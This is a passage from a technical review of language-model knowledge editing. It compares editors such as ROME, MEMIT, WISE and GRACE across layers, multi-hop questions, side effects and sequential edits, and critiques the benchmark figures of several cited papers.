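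Part of the explanation may be that the score misses some damage. Hase and colleagues compute specificity from the probability of the new object alone. Suppose an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, and the model then places another Seattle landmark in Portland with high confidence. The probability of "Paris" for that landmark has not changed, so the specificity score stays at 1 even though the answer is now wrong.

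### Layer 1 in the Llama models

The advice to edit middle layers suits the Llama models least, at least on CounterFact. Yoon and colleagues edited 1,000 CounterFact facts separately at every layer of Llama-3-8B, numbered 0 to 31. Layer 1, the second layer, had the best overall results. MEMIT, restricted to that layer, scored 100 for edit success, 98.05 for paraphrase generalisation and 85.61 for specificity. ROME had the same edit success and generalisation scores, and a specificity of 85.73. The two editors performed similarly across the layers.

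Yoon and colleagues found the same in Llama-2-7B using MEMIT. This contradicts *Editing Large Language Models*, which recommended layer 5 (also counting from 0) for Llama-2.

The unedited model would not score 100 on specificity, so a score of 85.61 doesn't necessarily mean that the edits disturbed 14% of the neighbouring facts. Few edits succeeded in the MEMIT run with $\lambda$ at one million, so its specificity of 87.64 gives a rough idea of what the unedited model would score. If the unedited model does score about the same, single edits at layer 1 lower specificity by only around two points.

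The exact figures need some caution. In the appendix of *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, the table for batches of 1,024 edits gives the same scores at $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$ as for single edits. At $\lambda = 100$, specificity changes sharply to 53.03. The two matching rows are probably single-edit results included in the batch table by mistake.

Datta and colleagues also found an early optimum for LLaMA2-7B on CounterFact, where edit success peaked at layer 4, specificity at layer 2 and the combined score at layer 3. Only paraphrase generalisation peaked in the middle layers, at layer 15. On the other four datasets, the combined score peaked between layers 7 and 16. The case for editing layer 1 may therefore depend partly on CounterFact, whose specificity prompts cover other subjects but not the edited subject's other properties.

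Neither sweep tested whether an edit in such an early layer also changes the model's answers about unrelated people with the same surname. It could, because their keys may still be very similar there.

### Where paraphrase generalisation peaks

In GPT-2 XL, edits generalise to paraphrases best at layers 17 and 18, close to where edit success peaks. In GPT-J, the choice of layer explains little more than a quarter of the variance in ROME's paraphrase scores. Much of the remaining variance must come from differences between the facts being edited.

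Gemma3-12B is an exception to this pattern, as its paraphrase scores peak at layer 40 of 48 on both zsRE and CounterFact. Datta and colleagues selected layers 39 and 38 using smaller samples, so the late peak is unlikely to be a fluke of one test set. On zsRE, the score was 92.94 at layer 40, compared with 70.41 at the layer selected by causal tracing.

Better generalisation may come with more side effects in this model. Specificity on zsRE was 94.21 at the layer selected by tracing. Datta and colleagues used the model's gradients to choose another layer, where the paraphrase score rose to 87.96 but specificity dropped to 77.36. More than a fifth of the predicted tokens on unrelated questions had changed, even though zsRE is normally an easy test of side effects.

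One possible explanation is that some edits make Gemma3-12B give the new answer almost regardless of the question. Such an edit would do well on paraphrases, which all have the same correct answer, but badly on questions about the subject's other properties, such as who designed the Space Needle. A specificity score for layer 40 on such questions would help test this explanation.

Results for late layers differ in the multimodal version of Gemma3. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, edits to the last three layers and edits to the traced layers scored within 0.4 points of each other on ordinary paraphrase generalisation and specificity. On a finer-grained test of generalisation, the last three layers scored 70.90 and the traced layers 75.01. The paper attributes this gap to late edits fitting only superficial associations.

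The late edits scored slightly higher on the matching fine-grained test of specificity, at 19.83 against 17.43, though both scores are very low. There was therefore still a trade-off between generalisation and side effects, but the standard tests barely showed it.

The best layer depends on the editing method as well as the model. *Backward Lens* (2024) describes another method that changes a single down-projection in GPT-2 XL. It worked best on CounterFact at layers 30 to 40, and the paper reports results for layer 35. With r-ROME, edit success on the same dataset peaked at layer 18.

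### How the combined score affects the choice

Because the measures disagree, papers often choose a layer by a combined score, and the formula can decide the result. Yoon and colleagues follow Meng and colleagues in using the harmonic mean, which is three divided by the sum of the reciprocals. For MEMIT at layer 1 of Llama-3-8B, this gives

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{98.05} + \frac{1}{85.61}} = 94.10$$

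The plain average of the same scores is 94.55, so the formula makes little difference when an edit does well on everything, but it makes a large difference for a weak edit. The other two rows of this table are invented.

| Edit | Success | Paraphrase | Specificity | Harmonic mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 1 | 100 | 98.05 | 85.61 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Weak edit at a late layer | 30 | 20 | 99 | 32.1 | 49.7 |
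| Moderate edit at a middle layer | 60 | 40 | 45 | 47.0 | 48.3 |

Of these two invented examples, the late layer has the higher plain average even though most edits there fail, while the middle layer has a much higher harmonic mean.

This is because the harmonic mean depends most on the lowest scores. If $H$ is the harmonic mean of three scores, raising one score $x$ by a point raises $H$ by about $H^2 / 3x^2$. For the weak edit, one more point of paraphrase generalisation adds about 0.86 to $H$, while one more point of specificity adds about 0.04. In a plain average, each would add a third of a point, so high specificity could offset the low scores of an edit that doesn't work.

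Datta and colleagues rescale all the measures a dataset supports to run from 0 to 1, then average them into an overall score. The best layers by this score are listed below, with the scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | zsRE | CounterFact | WikiCounterfact | WikiRecent | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 16 (82.86) | 16 (77.89) | 17 (69.61) | 21 (71.39) | 37 (81.33) |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 (86.45) | 3 (82.55) | 14 (76.56) | 12 (76.40) | 16 (87.71) |
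| Gemma3-12B | 19 (82.61) | 11 (73.86) | 41 (64.11) | 21 (65.29) | 15 (77.93) |

WikiBio is the outlier for GPT-2 XL, with the overall score peaking at layer 37 but edit success peaking at layer 19. WikiBio measures only edit success, specificity and fluency. An edit that does nothing gets full marks for specificity and probably scores well on fluency, so it can do well on two thirds of the overall score. The share of the score on which such an edit can do well is half on WikiCounterfact and WikiRecent, and a quarter on zsRE and CounterFact.

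In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, the best layer moves later as this share grows. Gemma3-12B doesn't follow the pattern, and the datasets differ in other ways, so the mix of measures is only part of the explanation.

On WikiBio, GPT-2 XL edited at the layer selected by causal tracing scored 68.94 for edit success, 56.92 for specificity and 89.27 for fluency, an average of 71.71. An edit that changed nothing would score 100 for specificity, so with the same fluency it would need an edit success of only 26 to reach a higher average. With teacher forcing on whole sentences, an unedited model may well predict 26% of the tokens correctly, and it would then score higher on average than the model edited at the traced layer.

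Layer 37 may be a reasonable choice for WikiBio. No layer scores above 82.56 for edit success or 89.27 for fluency, so layer 37 must have a specificity of at least 72 to reach its overall score of 81.33. That is at least 15 points higher than at the traced layer. Whether this gain is worthwhile depends on how much edit success is lost, which can't be determined from the overall score alone.

Adding or removing a measure can change which layer scores best, even when the edits stay the same. Hase and colleagues averaged edit success, paraphrase generalisation and specificity for GPT-J, then added the essence score to the average. The curve of average score across layers became flatter and moved slightly towards the middle layers.

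## Depth and reasoning with the changed fact

An edited model can answer every paraphrase of the edited prompt correctly and still give the old answer to a question that depends on the new fact. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

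Paraphrases usually contain the same subject, so the edited MLP receives a similar key each time. The Picasso question doesn't contain the word "Spain", so the model has to get from Picasso to Spain (the first hop) and from Spain to its capital (the second hop) while it processes a single prompt. Whether the edit affects the answer therefore depends on which layers carry out each hop.

### Where the two hops take place

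In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the two hops in six unedited models. For a prompt such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they copied the vector at "Imagine" into a second prompt that makes the model describe what the vector represents, and checked whether the description named John Lennon. They then looked for Yoko Ono in the vector at the final "is". The table gives the average layer at which each name first became readable.

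| Model | Total layers | First hop, question answered correctly | First hop, question answered wrongly | Final answer, question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

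In all six models, the result of the first hop appears on average about four to nine layers before the final answer. These averages include only the cases where the method could read the name, which for the first hop were between 41% and 78% of cases.

Biran and colleagues suggest that a two-hop question can fail because the first hop finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the knowledge needed for the second. The table supports this only modestly. The first hop came later in the failed cases in four models but slightly earlier in the other two. The gap reached three layers only in LLaMA 3 8B.

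They also tested the idea by taking a vector from a later layer and putting it back into an earlier one at the same token, so that the model processed it a second time. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. However, a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some of the successes could be luck.

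Zhang and colleagues studied GPT-J, which has 28 layers. At the last token of a two-hop prompt, the name of the intermediate subject (Spain, in the Picasso question) was most visible at layers 15 to 17, and the final answer at layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the intermediate name in the last token's vector made the answer less probable, mostly at layers 17 to 19. When the prompt named the country directly, the name had no such peak at the last token.

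They conclude that the model retrieves the second hop's fact from deeper MLPs at the last token, whereas for a direct question it retrieves the same fact from earlier MLPs at the subject. The evidence about timing is stronger than the evidence about MLPs. To test the MLPs, they removed the intermediate name from an MLP's output and measured the probability of the answer in that same output. "Spain" and "Madrid" probably have similar output vectors, so removing "Spain" could lower the probability of "Madrid" even if the MLP had not used "Spain" to retrieve it.

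### One edit at two depths

Suppose a ROME edit makes Picasso a citizen of Hungary, and the prompt is "The capital of the country of citizenship of Pablo Picasso is". The answer should now be Budapest.

An edit at layer 5 of GPT-J adds the new value to the residual stream at the end of "Picasso", before most of the model's layers have run. Attention can carry Hungary to the final "is" before layers 17 to 19, where the country affects the answer, and later layers can then retrieve Budapest.

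If the edit is at layer 20, attention can carry Hungary to the final token only from layer 21 onwards. By then, earlier layers have already brought Spain there, and Madrid is close to its peak. The edit comes too late for the second hop, from country to capital, but it can still pass a direct test such as "Pablo Picasso is a citizen of", because there the last few layers only have to supply the country.

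Changing the capital of Spain to Hartford raises the opposite problem. ROME stores this fact under the key for the word "Spain", but the prompt doesn't contain that word. The model identifies the country only after layer 5, so an edit at layer 5 isn't triggered. An edit at a later layer might be, but only if the vector that represents the unstated country produces a key similar to the one for the written word "Spain".

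### Testing ROME at four depths

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested both kinds of edit in GPT-J. They used two-hop questions from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing whether edited models can reason with new facts. The edited fact was the first hop in 240 questions and the second hop in 359. Example questions in the prompt encouraged the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. The paper's layer numbers probably start from 0, since its layer 5 is ROME's default.

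The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Direct" is a reworded question about the edited fact alone.

| Edited layer | First-hop edit, direct | First-hop edit, two-hop | Second-hop edit, direct | Second-hop edit, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

The two kinds of edit work best at opposite ends of this range, as the layer-by-layer account predicts. He et al. call the resulting failure "hopping too late", after the earlier paper. An editor cannot avoid this failure by choosing a single layer, because the same fact may be the first hop in one question and the second in another.

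Late edits also generalise poorly, which is visible in the direct questions. From layer 5 to layer 25, the average cosine similarity between a subject's key in the original prompt and in a reworded one fell from about 0.80 to about 0.50. When the wording changes, a late edit therefore receives a key less like the original. Layer 20 still scored 73.0 on CounterFact paraphrases, but this score hides much of the decline because it only requires the new object to be more probable than the old one.

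Poor generalisation could also explain why late first-hop edits fail on two-hop questions. Dividing each two-hop score by the direct score helps check this. Between layers 5 and 20, the ratio still falls from 31% to 10% for first-hop edits, and it rises from 5% to 36% for second-hop edits. Depth therefore seems to matter beyond its effect on paraphrases. However, the layer 20 results rest on few correct answers, with eight of 240 (3.3%) for first-hop edits and 36 of 359 (10.0%) for second-hop edits.

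The third failure, overfitting, occurs when the model stops after the first hop and answers "Hungary" instead of "Budapest". To measure it, He and colleagues counted the correct two-hop answers before and after removing the first-hop answer from the model's output. In the unedited model, the count rose only from 121 to 125. After edits at layer 5, it rose from 85 to 121, so the edited object had blocked about 30% of the answers that could have been right. These counts don't match the accuracies in the table (85 of 240 would be 35%), so the two analyses probably used different scoring.

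*CaKE* (2025) reports the same asymmetry with another editor. WISE, which adds a memory in a later layer, does worse when the changed fact is the first hop, while ROME does worse when it is the second.

### Redundant Editing

He and colleagues propose Redundant Editing, which writes the same fact into several layers so that at least one copy is in the right place. They run ROME separately on each chosen layer of the original model, then load all the edited matrices together.

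| Edited layers | First-hop edit, two-hop | Second-hop edit, two-hop | Average | CounterFact specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 | 620.9 |
| 5, 15 | 27.1 | 7.5 | 17.3 | 58.8 | 603.9 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 | 461.8 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 16.8 | 255.2 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 289.8 |

With six layers, average accuracy on two-hop questions almost doubles, from 16.1% to 31.6%. The whole gain comes from second-hop edits, since accuracy for first-hop edits falls by five points.

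On 100 CounterFact edits, the method severely reduced specificity, from 76.3 to 17.0, and made the generated text very repetitive. The paper's conclusion that the method maintains language quality does not fit these results. Even with three layers, specificity fell by more than 25 points, while the average gain on two-hop questions was four points.

Much of the damage probably comes from how the method combines the edits. ROME calculates each update as if that update alone had to change the answer, so six updates together are far stronger than necessary. Each edit also changes the inputs to the later edited layers, whose updates ROME calculated for the original model.

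Better reasoning may not explain all of the accuracy gain. After a second-hop edit, the new object is the correct answer to the two-hop question, so a model that gives it too readily can score well. After a first-hop edit, the same tendency produces wrong answers. Accuracy rose only for second-hop edits, where the model's accuracy on the unedited first hop fell from 74.9% to 50.1%. Overfitting also increased, and after first-hop edits to six layers, the new object blocked 56% of potentially correct answers. Comparing how often the model answers unrelated questions with the new object would help separate reasoning from this tendency.

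### Editing deeper layers with a two-hop prompt

Zhang and colleagues had already tried writing a fact into both earlier and deeper layers with a method called IFMET. It first edits earlier MLPs with an ordinary prompt such as "The capital city of Spain is". It then edits deeper MLPs with a prompt that doesn't name Spain, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". Both stages use PMET, an editor closely related to MEMIT.

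In one comparison, GPT-J edited with PMET reached 64.3% accuracy on multi-hop questions when the edited fact was the first hop, but only 2.9% when it was the second.

On MQuAKE-3K, a set of questions with chains of up to four hops, IFMET raised average accuracy from PMET's 11.2% to 23.0%. When the edited facts came late in the chain, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4%. The unedited model already gave the new answer to 7.0% of these questions, so PMET's edits had not helped with them. IFMET also reduced the share of old answers in this group from 41.9% to 24.3%.

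Letting the model write out its reasoning raised average accuracy to 17.0% with PMET and 31.0% with IFMET. Writing an intermediate answer puts the name of the country into the text, where it can trigger an ordinary edit, but IFMET was still more accurate than PMET.

An ablation on a smaller set of questions separates the effect of the deeper layers from that of the two-hop prompt.

| Second stage | Multi-hop accuracy | Edit success on direct prompts |
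|---|---|---|
| None (PMET alone) | 15.94 | 88.21 |
| Direct prompt, deeper layers | 17.69 | 100.00 |
| Two-hop prompt, earlier layers | 15.07 | 99.56 |
| Two-hop prompt, deeper layers | 28.38 | 99.56 |
| Two-hop prompt, deeper layers, without the first stage | 23.14 | 66.59 |

Neither change helped much alone, but together they raised accuracy by more than 12 points. The third and fourth rows use the same kind of prompt, so the difference between them is good evidence that depth matters here. The last row shows that the earlier edit is still necessary for direct questions.

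The setup in the second row resembles Redundant Editing because it uses a direct prompt to write the fact into both earlier and deeper layers. It gained less than two points. The editor and test questions differ, but the small gain is another reason to doubt that extra copies of a ROME edit repair the second hop.

IFMET's gains may depend partly on its training prompts. Zhang and colleagues built them from MQuAKE's own facts, so some may resemble the test questions. Using the method also requires finding a suitable preceding fact for every edit, either in a knowledge base or with the model.

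### Spillover to the subject's other relations

An edit can also change answers that don't depend on the new fact. After a ROME edit changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL placed him at the football club Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) calls this over-generalising and attributes it to editing at the last subject token, because the model hasn't yet processed the relation in the prompt at that point.

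To find where the model processes the relation, they adapted causal tracing by adding noise to the relation's words ("is a citizen of") instead of the subject's. The effects were strongest at the last relation token. In GPT-2 XL, restoring one MLP output there raised the answer's probability by 2.23 percentage points, averaged over all layers, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the last relation token is also where the model makes its prediction, and restoring a vector there helps in most kinds of tracing. A second measurement, more informative about depth, applied Geva and colleagues' attributes rate at that token, counting top-scoring words that fitted the relation instead of the subject, such as country names for citizenship. In GPT-2 XL, the rate rose up to layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Blocking MLPs reduced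 it much more than blocking attention did.

Their editor, RETS, therefore takes its key from the last relation token and edits a later layer: 36 in GPT-2 XL, 18 in GPT-J and 23 in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B. The key can now include both the subject and the relation. But the keys of different subjects with the same relation may be similar there, so an edit to Messi's language could change everyone's. RETS counters this by collecting the keys of other subjects in a matrix $K_r$ and adding them to ROME's $C$:

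$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\big((C + K_r K_r^T)^{-1}k_*\big)^T$$

where $\Lambda$ again makes the new matrix return $v_*$ for $k_*$. In the earlier two-dimensional example with $C$ as the identity, the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) moved by 0.6 of the full change. Including that key once in $K_r$ reduces the shift to about 0.37.

Liu and colleagues extended CounterFact with questions about the edited subject's other relations. An answer counts as preserved if the original object remains more probable than the newly inserted one.

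| Model and editor | Edit success | Paraphrase | Other subjects | Same subject's other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without $K_r$ | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 99.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
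| Llama-2-7B, RETS | 98.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

RETS protects the subject's other relations much better than ROME, by 30 to 37 points, but generalises less well and does more damage to other subjects. Its plain average across the four measures is within about a point of ROME's in every model. Fluency also fell, from 620.5 to 542.4 in GPT-J. RETS is therefore a better choice when preserving the model's other outputs about the subject matters most, and a worse one when users may phrase the question in many ways.

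It may also do worse on two-hop questions. A key taken at the end of "Pablo Picasso is a citizen of" is unlikely to recur when the prompt asks for the capital of his country, and an edit at layer 18 of GPT-J leaves few layers for the second hop. This is an inference from the design and would need testing on a dataset such as MQuAKE.

Li, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, argue for editing relations at much earlier layers. They used ROME to change how a GPT model names the relation between two things in a sentence, and report better paraphrase success at layer 5 (41.07%) than at layer 17 (40.71%). The difference is two items out of 560. The unedited model scored 39.29%, so neither edit generalised usefully.

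### When the old answer returns

Even a direct question can bring back the old answer if misleading text comes before it. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial editing. In its example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The model completes "The President of the United States is" correctly, but returns to Biden when the prompt starts with a question about whether Biden is the president.

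They tested three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old object, repetitions of its name, and a question that contains the old fact. With the Wikipedia summary, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned the old answer in 55.0% of cases after ROME edits, 52.8% after MEMIT and 72.5% after AlphaEdit, a method designed to keep its updates away from existing knowledge. All three editing methods had scored 100 for edit success.

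Xie and colleagues kept only the cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already returned the old answer, so these percentages do not estimate how often edits fail in general. That selection should raise the failure rates of those three editors, which makes AlphaEdit's higher rate notable.

To find out how the prefix works, the researchers copied vectors from a run with the prefix into a run without it. Vectors copied at the last subject token mattered in early layers, where they made the new answer less probable. Vectors copied at the last token of the prompt mattered in later layers, where they made the old answer more probable than the new one.

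The early effect seems to weaken the new fact instead of restoring the old one. Xie and colleagues decoded the vector at the last subject token and found that the prefix made the new answer less visible, for example at layers 5 to 15, but the old answer still ranked below it. This is likely because the prefix changes the subject's key, so the edited matrix no longer returns the full new value. That would fit Yan and colleagues' earlier finding that 512 tokens of unrelated text can change a key considerably.

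The old answer enters mainly through attention in later layers. After ROME edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, switching off the attention heads that most strongly promoted the old answer reduced its average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The new answer's probability rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so the old answer was still more likely. Editing an earlier MLP doesn't change these heads, and neither would editing more MLPs.

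Xie and colleagues believe the heads contain the original knowledge. They broke each head's output matrix into directions, selected those that contributed most to the old answer, and found that these decoded to the old answer far more often than to the new one. That comparison favours the old answer because they chose the directions for their contribution to it.

The heads could instead be copying the old answer from the prefix, which names or describes it in every test. Switching off the heads would lower the old answer's probability in either case. Using a prefix about a different person, who had never been the model's answer, would help distinguish stored knowledge from copying.

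### Rules that take several forms

Rules pose a similar problem, because a change to a formula should also change how the model explains the rule and applies it to numbers. RuleEdit, a 2026 benchmark, tests edits to 80 rules across the formula, the explanation and the numerical application. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 200 rules from mathematics and physics. One edit changes the geometric mean of two numbers from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$. The model should then describe it as the square root of the sum, and give 5 instead of 12 for the numbers 16 and 9.

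Wang and colleagues traced each form separately in four models. The effects at the last subject token peaked at these layers:

| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Numerical instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2–4 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 3–5 | 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7–9 | 15–16 |

The order resembles that of a two-hop question, in which the model first retrieves the rule and then applies it. But the traces cannot show that the model computes the instance from the formula. The 1,000 prompts for each form reuse material from the same 200 rules, so the sample is smaller than it appears.

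Distributed Multi-Layer Editing is an editor based on MEMIT. It writes the formula and description together into the early layers and the numerical instance separately into the middle layers. On average, it scored 13.9 percentage points higher than the strongest baseline on applying the rule to numbers, and 50.2 points higher on consistency across the three forms. On LLaMA-3-8B, it had lower edit success than some baselines.

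The choice of layers may account for only part of these gains. The baselines, including ROME and MEMIT, edited each form independently, while the new method edited all three forms of a rule. A model edited with all three forms should give more consistent answers whichever layers the edits are in. A test of depth alone would use MEMIT to write the same three forms into a single range of layers. The traces alone are weak support for the split, because Hase and colleagues found no useful link between where a fact's trace peaks and where an edit works best.

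## Methods that edit the late layers

ROME fails at a model's last layer because no attention follows the edit to carry the change from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. Editing methods that train weights by gradient can also work close to the output, because they can change how the model processes the final token, where it makes its prediction.

### How a gradient reaches the final token

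For one weight matrix $W$, the gradient of the training loss $L$ is a sum over token positions:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_i \delta_i x_i^T$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector that enters the matrix at position $i$ (ROME's key, if the matrix is a down-projection), and $\delta_i$ measures how the loss responds to a change in the matrix's output there. In the last layer, the output at a position affects only the prediction at that position. If the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the loss counts only the answer, $\delta_i$ is zero at "le" but not at "of". A gradient step therefore changes the matrix's response to the vector at "of", which ROME does not target.

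In the first layers, the vector at "of", the last word of the prompt, contains little information beyond the word itself, so an edit that responded to it would also affect many other sentences. By the later layers, attention has added information about the Space Needle and the relation, so the vector can distinguish this question from others. This is a reason to use a late layer for an edit that acts at the end of the prompt. In an earlier layer, the same gradient can also act at the subject's tokens, as ROME does.

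### MEND

MEND (2021) trains a second network to turn the pair $(x, \delta)$ into a better pair, and uses the product of that pair as the weight change. Training rewards the edited model for giving the new answer to reworded prompts and penalises changes in its output on unrelated prompts.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a plain gradient step for the key (1, 0) also moves the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6 of the full change. MEND can prevent this by replacing $x$ with (1, −0.75). The output for the edited key still moves by the full change, because the key's product with the new vector is 1. The product for (0.6, 0.8) is now 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so that output stays the same. However, the output for (0, 1), which the plain step left alone, now moves by 0.75 of the change in the opposite direction, so MEND has to learn from examples which keys matter.

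MEND usually edits the MLPs of the last few layers. For instance, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* applies it to layers 31 to 33 of Gemma3-4B and to the last three layers of two other models.

MEND works well for a single edit but soon fails over a series of edits. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) edited LLaMA-2-7B on zsRE with three editors that are often applied to late layers. Each cell gives edit success, paraphrase generalisation and specificity, out of 100.

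| Editor | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 95 / 93 / 98 | 26 / 28 / 28 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| GRACE | 99 / 36 / 100 | 96 / 16 / 100 | 96 / 15 / 100 | 93 / 8 / 100 |
| WISE | 98 / 92 / 100 | 94 / 88 / 100 | 90 / 81 / 100 | 77 / 72 / 100 |

The multimodal paper reports a similar collapse within ten edits in its own MEND-based editor. It attributes the collapse to drift, because the second network learned to correct gradients from the original weights and each edit moves the model further from them. This explanation does not depend on depth, and the editor already chose its layers separately for each edit, so moving MEND to other layers would probably not solve the problem.

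### GRACE and the reworded question

GRACE attaches a codebook to one chosen layer. Each entry holds a key (the layer's vector for the edited question), a replacement output and a radius. If the vector for a new question falls within the radius of a stored key, GRACE substitutes the stored output. Otherwise, the layer runs as usual.

This design preserves other answers almost perfectly but hardly generalises. After one edit, GRACE scored 36 on paraphrases, the same as the unedited model's accuracy on the dataset, so the edit probably did not help with reworded questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reworded question matches no key because a single token's vector is a poor measure of whether two questions mean the same thing.

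If missed matches were the only problem, the score would have stayed near 36, but it fell to 8 after 1,000 edits. Some reworded questions may also match the key of a different edit and retrieve its answer. Specificity would not reflect these errors, because Wang and colleagues measured it on search queries from a separate dataset, Natural Questions.

GRACE also stores only one trained vector per edit, which Wang and colleagues suspect has too little capacity for long text. When the edits replaced whole false sentences with sentences from Wikipedia, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 9.34 on the new text after 600 GRACE edits, compared with 3.12 after 600 WISE edits (lower is better).

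### How WISE routes a question

WISE copies the down-projection of one layer and trains only the copy, which it calls the side memory. For each question, it compares what the two matrices would output. If $a$ is the vector that enters them, $W$ the original and $W'$ the copy, the routing score is

$$\Delta(a) = \| (W' - W)\,a \|$$

WISE uses the side memory if this score exceeds the lowest score among the questions edited so far. Otherwise, it uses the original matrix.

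The score resembles the overlap between keys in ROME. If $W'$ were a ROME-edited matrix, $\Delta$ would be the absolute value of the overlap $p(k_*, k)$ times the size of the full change. In ROME, a key with an overlap of 0.6 receives 0.6 of the change, but a router with a threshold of 0.8 would give that key the original output.

Training widens the gap between the scores. Besides the usual loss on the new answer, WISE penalises high scores for unrelated questions, low scores for edited ones, and too small a difference between the two. After 1,000 edits, removing this extra loss lowered specificity from 100 to 72 but raised edit success from 77 to 84. The router therefore protects other answers but somewhat reduces edit success.

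Wang and colleagues also tried the side memory at different depths of LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers (0 to 31). It worked poorly at layers 0, 1 and 31, with specificity as low as 9.6. Middle layers did much better than the first ones. Layer 26 did best, with edit success and generalisation of about 80 and a specificity of 100. The researchers believe the first layers deal with basic grammar and the last one controls the choice of words too directly.

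A router that never selected the side memory would score 100 on specificity, so a score of 9.6 means that unrelated questions went through the side memory and their answers changed. In the first layers, this could happen because questions on different subjects share words such as "which" and "the", and their vectors still mostly reflect those words. In the last layer, the vector at the end of a question may mostly encode the next word, which unrelated questions can also share. The ablation does not test either explanation.

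### Recognising a question and reading an edit

The multimodal paper provides more direct evidence about what late vectors can distinguish. In BLIP2-OPT, it measured the cosine similarity between the vector at the prompt's last token, taken from a layer in the second half of the model, and the vector for the edited question.

| Compared with the edited question | Raw vector | After a trained classifier |
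|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | 94.7 | 93.2 |
| Unrelated text question | 17.3 | 6.7 |
| Related question about the same image | 75.4 | 69.7 |
| Unrelated question about the same image | 67.7 | 30.0 |

The raw vector easily separates a rewording from an unrelated text question, although the shared image probably explains part of the difference. It barely separates related from unrelated questions about the same image, and the trained classifier helps a great deal in that case. A late vector can therefore contain the information needed to recognise a question even if plain distance between vectors doesn't reveal it. This may be why GRACE fails where WISE's trained router succeeds.

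WISE edits a late layer because it has to recognise questions about an edited fact, and the layers before the edit turn a question into a vector that stays similar when the wording changes. If WISE acts at the final token, it doesn't need later attention to move the answer there, whereas ROME has to edit earlier so that attention in later layers can carry the edit to the final token.

This does not contradict the finding by He et al. that ROME's keys vary more between wordings in later layers. They measured keys at the subject's last token, whereas the vector at the end of the prompt can combine information from the whole question.

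A late memory still has a cost in reasoning, as WISE's weakness on changed first hops showed.

### Later tests of WISE

WISE did much worse in a later test on newer models. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made 3,000 edits in each of three models and had the edited models generate answers freely.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
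| zsRE | 4.2 / 3.5 | 15.9 / 11.3 | 7.7 / 5.2 |
| CounterFact | 19.8 / 13.1 | 25.1 / 4.6 | 20.2 / 10.2 |
| WikiBigEdit | 30.3 / 27.0 | 38.0 / 32.5 | 34.4 / 30.6 |

The cells give edit success and paraphrase generalisation. After 3,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, the WISE paper's reported average across these two measures and specificity was 71. Specificity was 100, so the other two averaged about 57.

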